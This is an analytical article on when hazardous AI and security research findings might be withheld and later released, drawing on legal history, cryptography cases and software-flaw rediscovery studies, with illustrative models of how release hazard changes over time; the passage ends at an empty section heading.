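# Time-limited secrecy and scheduled release for hazardous AI research findings

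## What is withheld and what a time limit does

Time-limited secrecy means withholding information until a set date or event. Governments do this with classified documents, and computer security researchers do it with software flaws. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice because some of their results could help someone do serious damage. A developer that withholds a result can leave the question of release open, or it can set a date or condition for release. Setting one makes sense only if someone can predict when the result will be safe to publish.

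A hazardous finding is a research result whose publication would raise the expected harm from misuse or accident. Withholding means keeping all or part of such a finding from the public, regardless of who decides or under what authority. The release hazard is the extra expected harm from publishing at a given moment compared with keeping the finding secret. A time limit rests on the expectation that this hazard will fall before the limit expires. The release hazard depends on the state of the world as well as on the finding. For example, publishing an attack on a popular web browser is dangerous when the attack is first discovered but close to harmless once every user has installed a fix.

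*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) places approaches to disclosure on a spectrum from full publication to none. Computer security is near the open end, since researchers usually publish a flaw after warning the manufacturer. Biosecurity, nuclear security and cryptography are more cautious. AI research overlaps with all of these fields, so a developer may withhold something like a software bug in one case and something like a weapons measurement in another.

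### Kinds of finding

A better training method makes it possible to build a more capable model, or an equally capable one with less computing power. The method does no harm by itself, but it lets more groups build systems that can cause harm. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Based on this analogy, they think governments may come to treat some training research as sensitive in its own right.

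An attack technique is a way of making a system fail or misbehave, such as an exploit for a bug or a phrasing that gets a chatbot past its safeguards. Whoever finds one can usually warn the people who maintain the system. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, points to cases where there is nobody to warn. A method for making realistic fake video relies on a feature of human eyesight, which no company can repair.

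A measured dangerous capability is a test result, such as a finding that a model can help a novice break into a certain kind of network. The result contains no instructions, but it tells readers that the attempt is worth making. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this an attention hazard. They distinguish it from a product hazard, which is software that an unskilled person can use directly for harm, and a data hazard, which is detailed information, such as blueprints or model files, that a moderately skilled person could exploit. The remedies can conflict. Silence about voice cloning keeps the idea from swindlers, but public alarm may be what pushes telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number.

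Finally, an AI model can produce a scientific result about something other than AI, such as a proof, a molecule or a weakness in a cipher. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) gave no date for releasing the methods. Such a result exists independently of the model that found it, so restricting access to the model is not enough to keep the result secret.

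Some findings are hard to classify. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem", in which research advances by such small steps that nobody can say which one was dangerous, and a "composition problem", in which two harmless results combine into a harmful one. The composition problem complicates any scheme that sets release dates for findings one at a time, because a reviewer could properly clear a result that becomes harmful when combined with one already public.

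### Findings, weights and access

Withholding a finding is different from withholding a model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model. A developer can keep the weights and let selected customers use the model over the internet. By April 2026, leading AI companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, over worries about cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article.

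Partnership on AI distinguishes an insight from the artifact that embodies it. A researcher may publish the insight and withhold the trained model, or release a useful model without explaining how to train one. OpenAI did roughly the former in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, when it described the system in a paper but held back the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, note that many prominent researchers attacked the decision, one of them suggesting that it was either futile or a way to create hype. The creators of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video, published their method but not their code. Three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which Ovadya and Whittlestone think made harmful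 use far less likely.

The distinction matters for time limits because access is partly reversible. A company can cut off a customer who abuses its model, but it cannot take back a method once people have read it. The law may also treat the two differently. Mark and Scher expect the US First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, to protect training algorithms, which people can read much as they read other text, but probably not the weights.

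### Who can impose secrecy

A company can keep its own findings secret without anyone's permission. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, so a researcher who publishes without permission breaches a contract, and trade secret law lets the company sue people who steal the information. These protections don't stop an outsider from discovering the same thing independently. They also have no expiry date, since a trade secret lasts for as long as its owner can keep it.

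Governments can classify research, but their power to do so in private laboratories is limited. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A discovery that a private developer makes with its own money would normally fall outside the order. The order also requires officials, with narrow exceptions, to set a date or event for declassification when they classify information.

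Two statutes go further. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret until it withdraws the order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016) counted 49 such orders in fiscal year 2016 against private inventors who had worked without government support. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain nuclear weapons information secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private researcher creates it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, as Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains. Officials seem to have applied the doctrine to private work only a handful of times. FAS once reported a single case, then issued a correction after a serving and a former head of classification at the Department of Energy each recalled another.

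Mark and Scher think Congress would need a new statute to extend the born-secret doctrine to AI research, and that the statute would run into the rule against prior restraint, which is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher find only one case in which a court directly addressed born secrets. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the suit after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. In that case the government could point to what nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher saw no comparable evidence for AI when they wrote in 2025, and this lack of evidence is arguably the weakest point in any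 plan to classify AI research.

Officials can also make informal requests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked leading AI laboratories to pause work that might help break encryption, and that this was kept secret for months. Outsiders have no text to read when a request is informal, so they cannot tell whether it has an end date.

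Lastly, researchers can agree among themselves to withhold findings. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues began to hold back papers on nuclear fission because they feared a German bomb. Probably the most important was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of security classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that the German effort might have gone very differently had its scientists seen the American figure. This is strong evidence that voluntary secrecy can matter, but it worked only because the German scientists got their own measurement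 wrong.

### Timing rules

Ovadya and Whittlestone object to treating publication as a yes-or-no decision, and they divide it into what to release, to whom, and when. Their timing options are immediate release, timed release, periodic evaluation, evented release and staged release. They do not list indefinite withholding, but a finding stays withheld indefinitely if its holder chooses none of these options.

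Timed release means publishing a finding on a date fixed in advance. For example, a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, tells the manufacturer, and announces that she will publish in ninety days. She has to guess how long the repair will take. If she guesses badly, she either helps attackers or keeps users uninformed for longer than necessary. The advantage is that her public commitment binds her to the date. A sunset clause is a looser version, under which secrecy ends on the set date unless someone acts to extend it, so the burden falls on whoever wants more secrecy.

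Setting a review date, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call periodic evaluation, fixes when the next decision will be made but not what it will be. A laboratory that has measured a dangerous capability might meet every two months to ask whether defences have caught up. It doesn't have to forecast when they will, which is an advantage when the forecast would be a guess. The weakness is that a committee can answer "not yet" at six meetings in a row and so keep the finding secret for a year without ever deciding to withhold it for that long.

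With a release condition, an event triggers publication. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes the simplest version, in which the harmful result is held until an effective countermeasure is ready and the two are published together. Ovadya and Whittlestone offer a different trigger, someone else replicating or publicising the same technology. A condition tracks the danger more closely than a fixed date can, if the event happens and people notice it. A full countermeasure to realistic fake video may never arrive, in which case the result would be withheld indefinitely. A rival who makes the same discovery and keeps it secret would not trigger publication.

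Staged release makes a system available in steps. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 first and larger ones over the following months, while watching for misuse. The equivalent for a finding is partial disclosure, which means publishing some layers, such as the finding's existence or a proof that it is real, while withholding the method. This assumes that the published layers don't reveal the withheld ones. In one failure that Partnership on AI imagines, an organisation misjudges which parts are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the whole system from them.

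Indefinite withholding needs the least effort of all. A company files an internal report and assigns nobody to reopen it.

None of the rules resolves the conflict between holding an organisation to a deadline and hiding that there is something to find. A public deadline puts pressure on the holder to meet it, because outsiders can complain when it passes, but it also creates an attention hazard by revealing that a finding exists. A private deadline avoids that hazard, but nobody outside the organisation can enforce it.

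### The cases for openness and for secrecy

One argument for openness is that it helps researchers catch errors. Without peer review and replication, Partnership on AI argues, researchers get less feedback and fall into groupthink, and a mistaken belief about a danger can survive for years if only its discoverers may examine it. Defenders also need the details, because they cannot easily build protection against a technique they have never seen. Researchers who hold back a discovery for safety's sake lose credit for it if they cannot register it without publishing in full. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because a company may present an overly restrictive policy as social responsibility when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises a similar concern about safety work, which it calls "safety hoarding", in which laboratories may have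 incentives to withhold results that would help everyone make AI safer. Government secrecy invites the same suspicion. In 2026 the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of new models, and a columnist at Semafor observed that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

The case for secrecy rests on two concerns, misuse and faster AI development. Many people who would like to do harm lack the skill to turn a research idea into a working tool, and every published detail lowers the skill required. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this process an access ratchet, because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo. A developer can publish a withheld finding later but cannot make a published one secret again. The concern about speed applies mostly to training methods. Publishing one speeds up every developer, including careless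 ones and rival states, and leaves less time to make the resulting systems safe. Defenders of secrecy need not claim that it works forever. Partnership on AI describes restricted release as a way to make misuse more difficult and inconvenient, which reduces the number of capable attackers and allows more time to prepare.

Some people value openness for its own sake and reject all restrictions. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of the remaining disagreement comes from factual beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Whether restriction works depends largely on how much time it gains. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish the same finding in three months gains at most three months by staying silent, and that time helps only if defenders can use it.

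## How the danger of a withheld finding changes with time

A laboratory that expects a rival to publish the same finding in three months knows roughly when keeping it secret will stop mattering. Most holders of a hazardous finding have no such forecast, so they have to ask what makes publication dangerous and whether those conditions are changing fast enough for a release date to help.

### What moves the release hazard

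Publishing a finding does damage only through people who want to cause harm, don't already have the finding, can reach a vulnerable target and can use what they read. The release hazard at time t, written H(t), therefore depends on three factors. L is the share of dangerous actors who still lack the finding, and it falls as they rediscover it, steal it or buy it. E is the share of targets still exposed, and it falls as owners install repairs. U is the ease of use, and it rises as computing gets cheaper and software takes over work that once required skill. If all three start at 1 and the hazard starts at 100, then

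H(t) = 100 × L(t) × E(t) × U(t).

Suppose that each year half of the remaining attackers make the discovery themselves, owners repair half of the remaining targets, and the finding becomes twice as easy to use. The hazard then halves every year, because ½ × ½ × 2 is ½. Without the repairs, it stays constant. If there are no repairs and only a fifth of the remaining attackers make the discovery each year, the hazard rises by 60 percent a year.

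A flaw in widely used software is a typical example of a danger that falls with time, since developers can often write a patch within weeks and many programs update themselves. The danger from a 2003 paper by Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, fell much more slowly. Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and he saw no simple and complete fix except giving up master keys, so waiting two years to publish would have left nearly as many buildings vulnerable.

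The danger can also rise. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a finding that relies on a technique about to get much cheaper. One of the paper's cases probably fits. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice, and critics feared that the same change would help smallpox escape its vaccine. Smallpox no longer circulates, so an attacker would first have had to obtain the virus. By 2018 another team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, which suggested that smallpox might be made the same way. The danger can also jump when a finding is one piece of a puzzle and somebody publishes the other pieces.

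The formula treats the harm as a single episode that ends when defenders adjust. If they can't adjust, the harm continues for years, and H has to include the later period, when the finding may be easier to use. For this reason Lewis and colleagues recommend weighing both the present and the forecast hazard. Existing procedures are better at measuring the present hazard. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, researchers assess a project's risk while drafting the proposal, again early in the work and again at the end. These assessments show how high the risk is and perhaps roughly whether it is rising or falling, but choosing a release date requires an estimate of how fast it will change over months or years.

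The factors also affect one another. Cheaper computing makes a finding easier to use and easier to rediscover, so U and L change together but have opposite effects on H. The release date can also change E. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a software maker that knows about a flaw and found that the maker typically releases the patch later than is best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the maker to work faster.

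### When waiting pays

Secrecy also harms defenders and other researchers. Suppose this harm comes to c units a month, on the same scale as H. The total harm from publishing in month T is then H(T) + cT, so waiting another month reduces the total only while H is falling by more than c a month.

Let c be 2, and let H start at 100 and halve every 12 months. A quantity that halves every 12 months loses about 5.8 percent of its current value each month, so at first H falls by nearly 6 a month, well above the cost of secrecy. The monthly fall shrinks to 2 when H reaches about 35, which takes about 18 months. Releasing then costs 71 in total, against 100 for publishing at once. The same calculation for other half-lives gives:

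| H halves every | Monthly fall at the start | Best release | H at release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.6 | month 15 | 17 | 48 |
| 12 months | 5.8 | month 18 | 35 | 71 |
| 24 months | 2.9 | month 13 | 69 | 95 |
| 60 months | 1.2 | at once | 100 | 100 |

The more slowly a finding's danger fades, the later the best release date, but only up to a point, after which the best date moves earlier. Slower fading means the danger takes longer to fall to any given level, which favors waiting longer, but it also means each month of waiting achieves less, which favors releasing sooner. The second effect outweighs the first once the danger's half-life exceeds about 13 months, and above about 35 months no delay is worthwhile. A holder who learns that a finding's danger is fading more slowly than expected should therefore sometimes publish earlier.

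The units are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. With a half-life of 12 months, doubling c to 4 brings the best release forward by a year, to about month 6, and halving c delays it by a year. Few people could estimate the monthly loss from keeping a finding secret to within a factor of two. Commey (2026) had a similar problem in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which uses a more elaborate model of when to release an AI model's weights. With the starting assumptions, the best period of exclusive access for selected defenders was 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. Under some other assumptions, the best period was either a few days or nearly two years, and the two were almost equally good.

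The month-by-month rule also assumes that H falls smoothly. Suppose instead that H stays at 100 for three months and then drops to 5, because a patch reaches every user at once. A holder following the rule would publish on the first day, since H isn't falling, yet waiting three months lowers H by 95 for a loss of only 6. When the hazard falls in steps, the holder has to compare the whole drop with the total loss from waiting for it. To do that, the holder can either forecast when the repair will arrive or make the repair a condition of release.

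If H stays constant, a release date only postpones the harm. Publishing after two years causes 100 in harm plus 48 in losses from secrecy, compared with 100 in harm for publishing today. Never publishing avoids the 100 but loses 24 a year indefinitely, so it is better only if the holder gives distant losses much less weight than present ones, in this example by discounting them at more than 24 percent a year. A later release date is never the best choice.

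When a finding grows more dangerous with time, the options are still to publish it now or withhold it indefinitely, and releasing it at a date in between is even worse. The growing danger can be a reason to publish early if defenders need years to prepare and few people can use the finding yet. Some experts defended the mousepox paper on roughly these grounds, because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

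### The chance that a secret survives

How fast L falls depends largely on rediscovery, and the simplest assumption is that each rival makes the discovery at a constant rate. Commey assumes constant rates for every way an actor might get a comparable model, including independent development, theft, leaks and foreign releases, and shows that the rates of separate routes add up. The rates of separate groups add up in the same way, so five groups with a rate of 20 percent a year each have a combined rate of 100 percent a year. The chance that none of them has made the discovery after one year is then e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. If each group instead had a 20 percent chance of making the discovery within the year, that figure would be 33 percent. The figures differ because a rate applies continuously to the chance that a group has not yet made the discovery, so a rate of 20 percent a year gives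 an 18 percent chance within the year. These rates are made up, and the next section covers measured ones.

The 37 percent is the chance that nobody else has the finding, not the share of the release hazard that remains. After a year, each of the five groups still has an 82 percent chance of lacking it. If the groups keep their discoveries to themselves, publishing would still inform most of them, and the hazard has fallen by only 18 percent. With c at 2 and no repairs, a decline that slow never justifies waiting. If instead the first group to succeed immediately told the other four, the hazard would fall by 63 percent in a year, and the best time to release would be at about 17 months. Sharing among attackers can therefore matter as much as their skill.

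Waiting reduces the hazard of publishing a finding because attackers are going to learn it anyway, so publication adds less and less to what they already have. But the world can become more dangerous in the meantime, because attackers who have the finding can use it against defenders who have never heard of it. The monthly harm from secrecy, c, therefore rises as rediscovery spreads. If c climbs from 2 towards 6, the best release date in the sharing example moves from month 17 to about month 9.

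Commey's central result is that restriction gives a head start to whichever group obtains a substitute faster, sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders. A private warning can help if its recipients act on it in time. If a selected group of defenders needs two years on average to install its protection and attackers need three months on average to get the capability, a one-year head start works in only 11 percent of cases, and an endless one does barely better, at one in nine. Under Commey's starting assumptions, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start works about 70 percent of the time. These figures leave out leaks by the defenders who receive the warning.

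Constant, independent rates are a simplifying assumption. Groups that depend on the same missing tool may all succeed in the week somebody releases it, and discovery rates will rise each year in a field that is making progress. Theft may be getting easier too. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Its main evidence is large data breaches, which support a higher rate of theft but don't bear on independent discovery.

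A holder doesn't always need to know the rate, since a lower bound on the time attackers need can be enough. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) includes a scenario in which researchers know that attackers will need at least nine months to find a flaw and at least a year to have a working attack, but cannot predict whether they ever will. If the manufacturer can get a repair to its users in six months, the researchers can publish then without guessing what attackers would have done later.

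### What quiet years prove

The rate of rediscovery is usually unknown, but the longer a finding stays secret, the more likely it is that the rate is low. Suppose a laboratory thinks the combined rate is equally likely to be 5 percent or 100 percent a year. The chance of two years without a rediscovery is about 90 percent at the low rate and about 14 percent at the high rate. If two years pass without one, the laboratory should put the odds of the low rate at 90 to 14, a probability of about 87 percent. On this reasoning, a finding that has already stayed secret for a while is a good candidate for further secrecy.

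Hostile actors can rediscover a withheld finding without anyone else knowing. An academic who makes the same discovery will probably publish it, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group has every reason not to. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a country should use a secret software flaw, given that using it today may prevent it from working later. In the model, the best choice is often to save the flaw until the stakes are high. Even active use can go unnoticed for months. According to Threatpost, a security news site, the paper's benchmark for stealth was the 312 days that such attacks lasted on average in earlier research. Rediscovery by a rival AI developer is just as hard to detect if the developer also withholds the finding.

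The calculation can allow for rediscoveries that stay secret. If only one rediscovery in five becomes public, two years of public silence raise the probability of the low rate from 50 percent to only 59 percent, and the chance that somebody else already has the finding is more than one in three. If no rediscovery ever becomes public, the silence is no evidence about the rate. Silence is stronger evidence in fields where most capable people publish, and weakest where the likely discoverers are spies.

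### When publication favours defenders

L, E and U describe what attackers gain from publication but not what defenders gain. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication helps attackers more when they could not have discovered the finding or got it from one another, and when they can understand and apply it. It helps defenders more when they would otherwise have missed the problem, when it draws more people into working on a solution, and when there is an effective solution that is easy to spread.

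The attackers who gain most from a finding's release are in what has been called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use it but not to make it themselves. Over time, better tools let more people use the finding, which brings them into the zone, while rediscovery becomes easier, which takes others out. The hazard falls only if more people leave than enter. The zone also differs between the parts of a publication. An original insight matters most to capable groups that couldn't quite reach it themselves, while finished code matters most to people who could not have written it, so one release date is unlikely to suit both.

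Nearly every consideration favours publishing software flaws, because attackers are likely to find them anyway and a patch removes the problem completely. The opposite was true of nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when a centrifuge blueprint would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb but would not have helped anyone design a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the nuclear case than computer scientists tend to assume, because AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, relying on people's trust in familiar voices. Software that detects fakes may not help much, since it can be expensive to run and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer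 security.

The dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages, tests the framework. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. Their replication showed that L can fall quickly, but the comparison with software is weaker. A month's delay works for software only if a patch is ready by the end of it, and no patch stops people from believing plausible generated text. Shevlane and Dafoe add that holders should consider the whole population of possible attackers, most of whom are less capable than a government or a pair of good students.

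They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, nobody would withhold anything, so they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The advice is sound until a rival publishes. After that, most of the hazard of disclosure is gone, and further silence mainly harms the holder and the defenders who rely on the holder for information.

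The framework's verdict on AI is harder to apply today. The main examples in 2020 were faked voices and machine-written text, but AI systems now also find software bugs, which are as easy to patch as bugs found by people. The framework works better for individual findings than for AI as a whole. It also compares attackers and defenders at a single moment, so someone choosing when to release a finding would have to reapply it for each later date under consideration.

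### Whether secrecy can be undone

Defenders of secrecy argue for withholding a finding when in doubt, and their argument doesn't depend on knowing any of these quantities. Because of the access ratchet that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, only the decision to withhold can be reversed if it proves mistaken.

The environmental economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, there can be extra value in waiting, because the decision-maker may learn something. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates this with a forest that a government can clear now or later but cannot restore. Similarly, a withheld finding can be published now or later but cannot be withdrawn once published. Suppose there are even odds that publication would do 60 units of good or 40 of harm, so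 publishing now is worth 10 on average. Suppose also that a three-month test would settle which, and that each month of delay loses 2 units. The holder could then publish only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 30 minus 6, or 24. If the test would settle nothing, waiting would be worth 10 minus 6, or 4, and the holder should publish today. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only when the holder can learn something by waiting, so a holder who appeals to it ought to be able to say what they expect to learn and by when.

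The argument also assumes that the information will arrive whatever the holder decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". In research, learning often depends on openness. In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. With the journal's consent, the researchers withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received and tested the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, contradicting the original results. The researchers had acted carefully, but secrecy delayed both the treatment they were waiting for and the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than they thought.

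Secrecy isn't fully reversible either. The holder can end it, but nobody can undo attacks that defenders might have prevented had they known of the finding sooner. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, finds a similar problem in climate policy, where emissions do lasting damage and money spent on cutting them can't be recovered. The first irreversibility favours acting early and the second favours waiting, and economists can't say in general which effect is stronger. The holder can also suddenly lose the option to keep waiting if the finding leaks or someone else rediscovers and publishes it. This happened in part with the bird flu experiments of 2011. The virologist Ron Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference in Malta when a US advisory board recommended against publishing it, and the dispute that followed drew more attention to it.

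The argument from irreversibility justifies a short delay when a specific test or repair is coming, and it favours caution when the possible harm is enormous and nobody can repair the targets, but it is a weak reason for open-ended secrecy. Even where waiting has extra value, that value may be small. In one study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Someone deciding when to publish a hazardous finding would probably also do better to spend their effort estimating how quickly others will make the same discovery and how quickly defenders can repair what it threatens.

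## How soon someone else makes the same discovery

The best-known official estimate of how long secrets last is a guess by nine scientists and engineers, including Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb. In a report issued by the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense, they doubted that classified information would stay secure for five years and thought one year a more realistic assumption. They recommended that most classified documents carry an expiry date one to five years away, which officials could extend only with clear evidence that circumstances had changed.

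The task force had no data behind these figures. It wrote that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but that nobody should rely on secrecy for vital information for more than one. The two figures are compatible. At a constant rate, a secret that lasts five years on average has an 18 percent chance of getting out in the first year, which is a lot for something vital. The estimate counted spying and leaks as well as independent discovery, so it overstates how fast rivals make discoveries by themselves.

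The task force drew its evidence mostly from nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had quickly learned of America's wartime bomb work, and the task force said that secrecy had not long delayed British or Chinese hydrogen bombs. Britain tested one in 1957 and China in 1967, five and fifteen years after the United States, so these cases give little support to an estimate of one year. The members also said that no country had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work. But they could not have known about important discoveries that were still secret, such as one that a British government employee had made that same year.

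Others who dealt with secrets disagreed. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on US practice, quotes Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, as saying that the country kept a method of detecting submarines secret for years, to great advantage. It also quotes John Foster, a former Pentagon research director, who told Congress in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years. According to the handbook, how quickly technical information loses its value depends on how fast the field is moving and how hard rivals are working on it. Some conventional weapons technology was obsolete in about five years, while some nuclear data had stayed classified for more than forty. Other countries may have worked out the nuclear data long before that, so the forty years show only how long the government kept it classified.

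### Two cases from cryptography

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, but he didn't know any mathematics that would do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced a method equivalent to Cocks's, now called RSA. So GCHQ had the idea to itself for about six years, Cocks's method for under four and Williamson's for about two.

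The hard part was probably thinking of the question. Few people outside government had reason to ask it in 1970, but by the mid-1970s Diffie and Hellman were wondering how strangers on a computer network could communicate privately. After they published the question, the MIT team took less than a year to find an answer that GCHQ had taken more than three years to reach. Partial disclosure is therefore risky, because announcing that a problem has a solution may give away the part that takes others longest.

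Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. This technique attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the encrypted versions differ. IBM's engineers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), later the US government's standard cipher, and they strengthened DES against it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), because the technique would work against many other ciphers. The Israeli academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s and published it in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of it.

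The interval was probably long because very few people outside government and IBM studied this type of cipher, and IBM had already protected the cipher they studied most, so the technique didn't produce an easy success there. Secrecy also did harm, because designers who had never heard of the technique kept producing ciphers that were weak against it, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL in 1987.

These intervals, all from one field and starting in the same decade, range from two to sixteen years, so they don't give a planner a single number to use. They suggest that a secret lasts longer when outsiders have no reason to look for it, and a holder can try to judge whether outsiders have such a reason.

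### Rates from software flaws

Software flaws have measurable rates of rediscovery, because thousands of them exist and someone often records who found each one and when. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system, and these came from a private group, code-named BUSBY, whose products governments use. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the flaw underlying each exploit had since become public.

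*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates how long a flaw stays unknown to the public after BUSBY finds it, using 127 exploits with suitable records. The average was 6.9 years and the median about five. A quarter became public within a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of the flaws, such as the type of error or the operating system, reliably predicted how long they would stay unknown, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern.

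Ablon and Bogart also found that if the owner of a stockpile removes publicly known flaws once a year, a median of 5.76 percent become known between removals. The figure is 0.87 percent with removal every ninety days, and 40 percent over the full fourteen years with no removal. The 40 percent appears to include eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found 340 flaws, or 12.7 percent, that two separate parties had reported. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but its records are poor. For example, they credit only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that a Google researcher and a Finnish company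 found within days of each other.

These are corrected figures. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the version they had published that July. For some of the Chrome duplicates, Google's automatic testing system or a single person had reported the same flaw twice. Removing such cases lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

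The press took up the lower estimate, as in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. But the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. If flaws become public at a constant rate, as Ablon and Bogart assumed when estimating the average, an average life of 6.9 years means that 13.5 percent become public in a year. That is more than twice their yearly figure of 5.76 percent and close to the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found. Ablon and Bogart's two results probably differ because their estimate of average life leaves out exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaw had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while their yearly figure keeps many of them in the total. The yearly figure is also a median of results that varied widely from year to year.

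The samples differ too. BUSBY looked for flaws it could exploit reliably and had no interest in reporting them. People who report flaws in Chrome often want a reward from Google, and many use similar automatic tools that feed a program junk data until it crashes, so they tend to find the same flaws. About 60 percent of BUSBY's exploits worked against software whose code is not public, whereas Herr and colleagues studied only open code, which anyone can search.

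The higher rates also come from observing flaws for much less than a year. People stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, so the count covers only the weeks or months between the first report and the patch. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second report within one month. At a constant rate that would be 58 percent within a year, but the actual figure was 10.2 percent. Patches account for part of the gap. The rest is probably because some flaws are so easy to find that several people find them almost at once, while others may stay hidden for years. If so, the constant rate in the survival formula is too low for the first weeks of a secret and too high later.

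Exploit sellers report shorter lifespans. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. However, researchers interviewed by Ablon and Bogart said that most of their exploits became unusable because programmers changed the code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. Both causes matter to a seller, but only the second is relevant to how soon someone else might rediscover a hazardous finding.

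### Discoverers who share a tool

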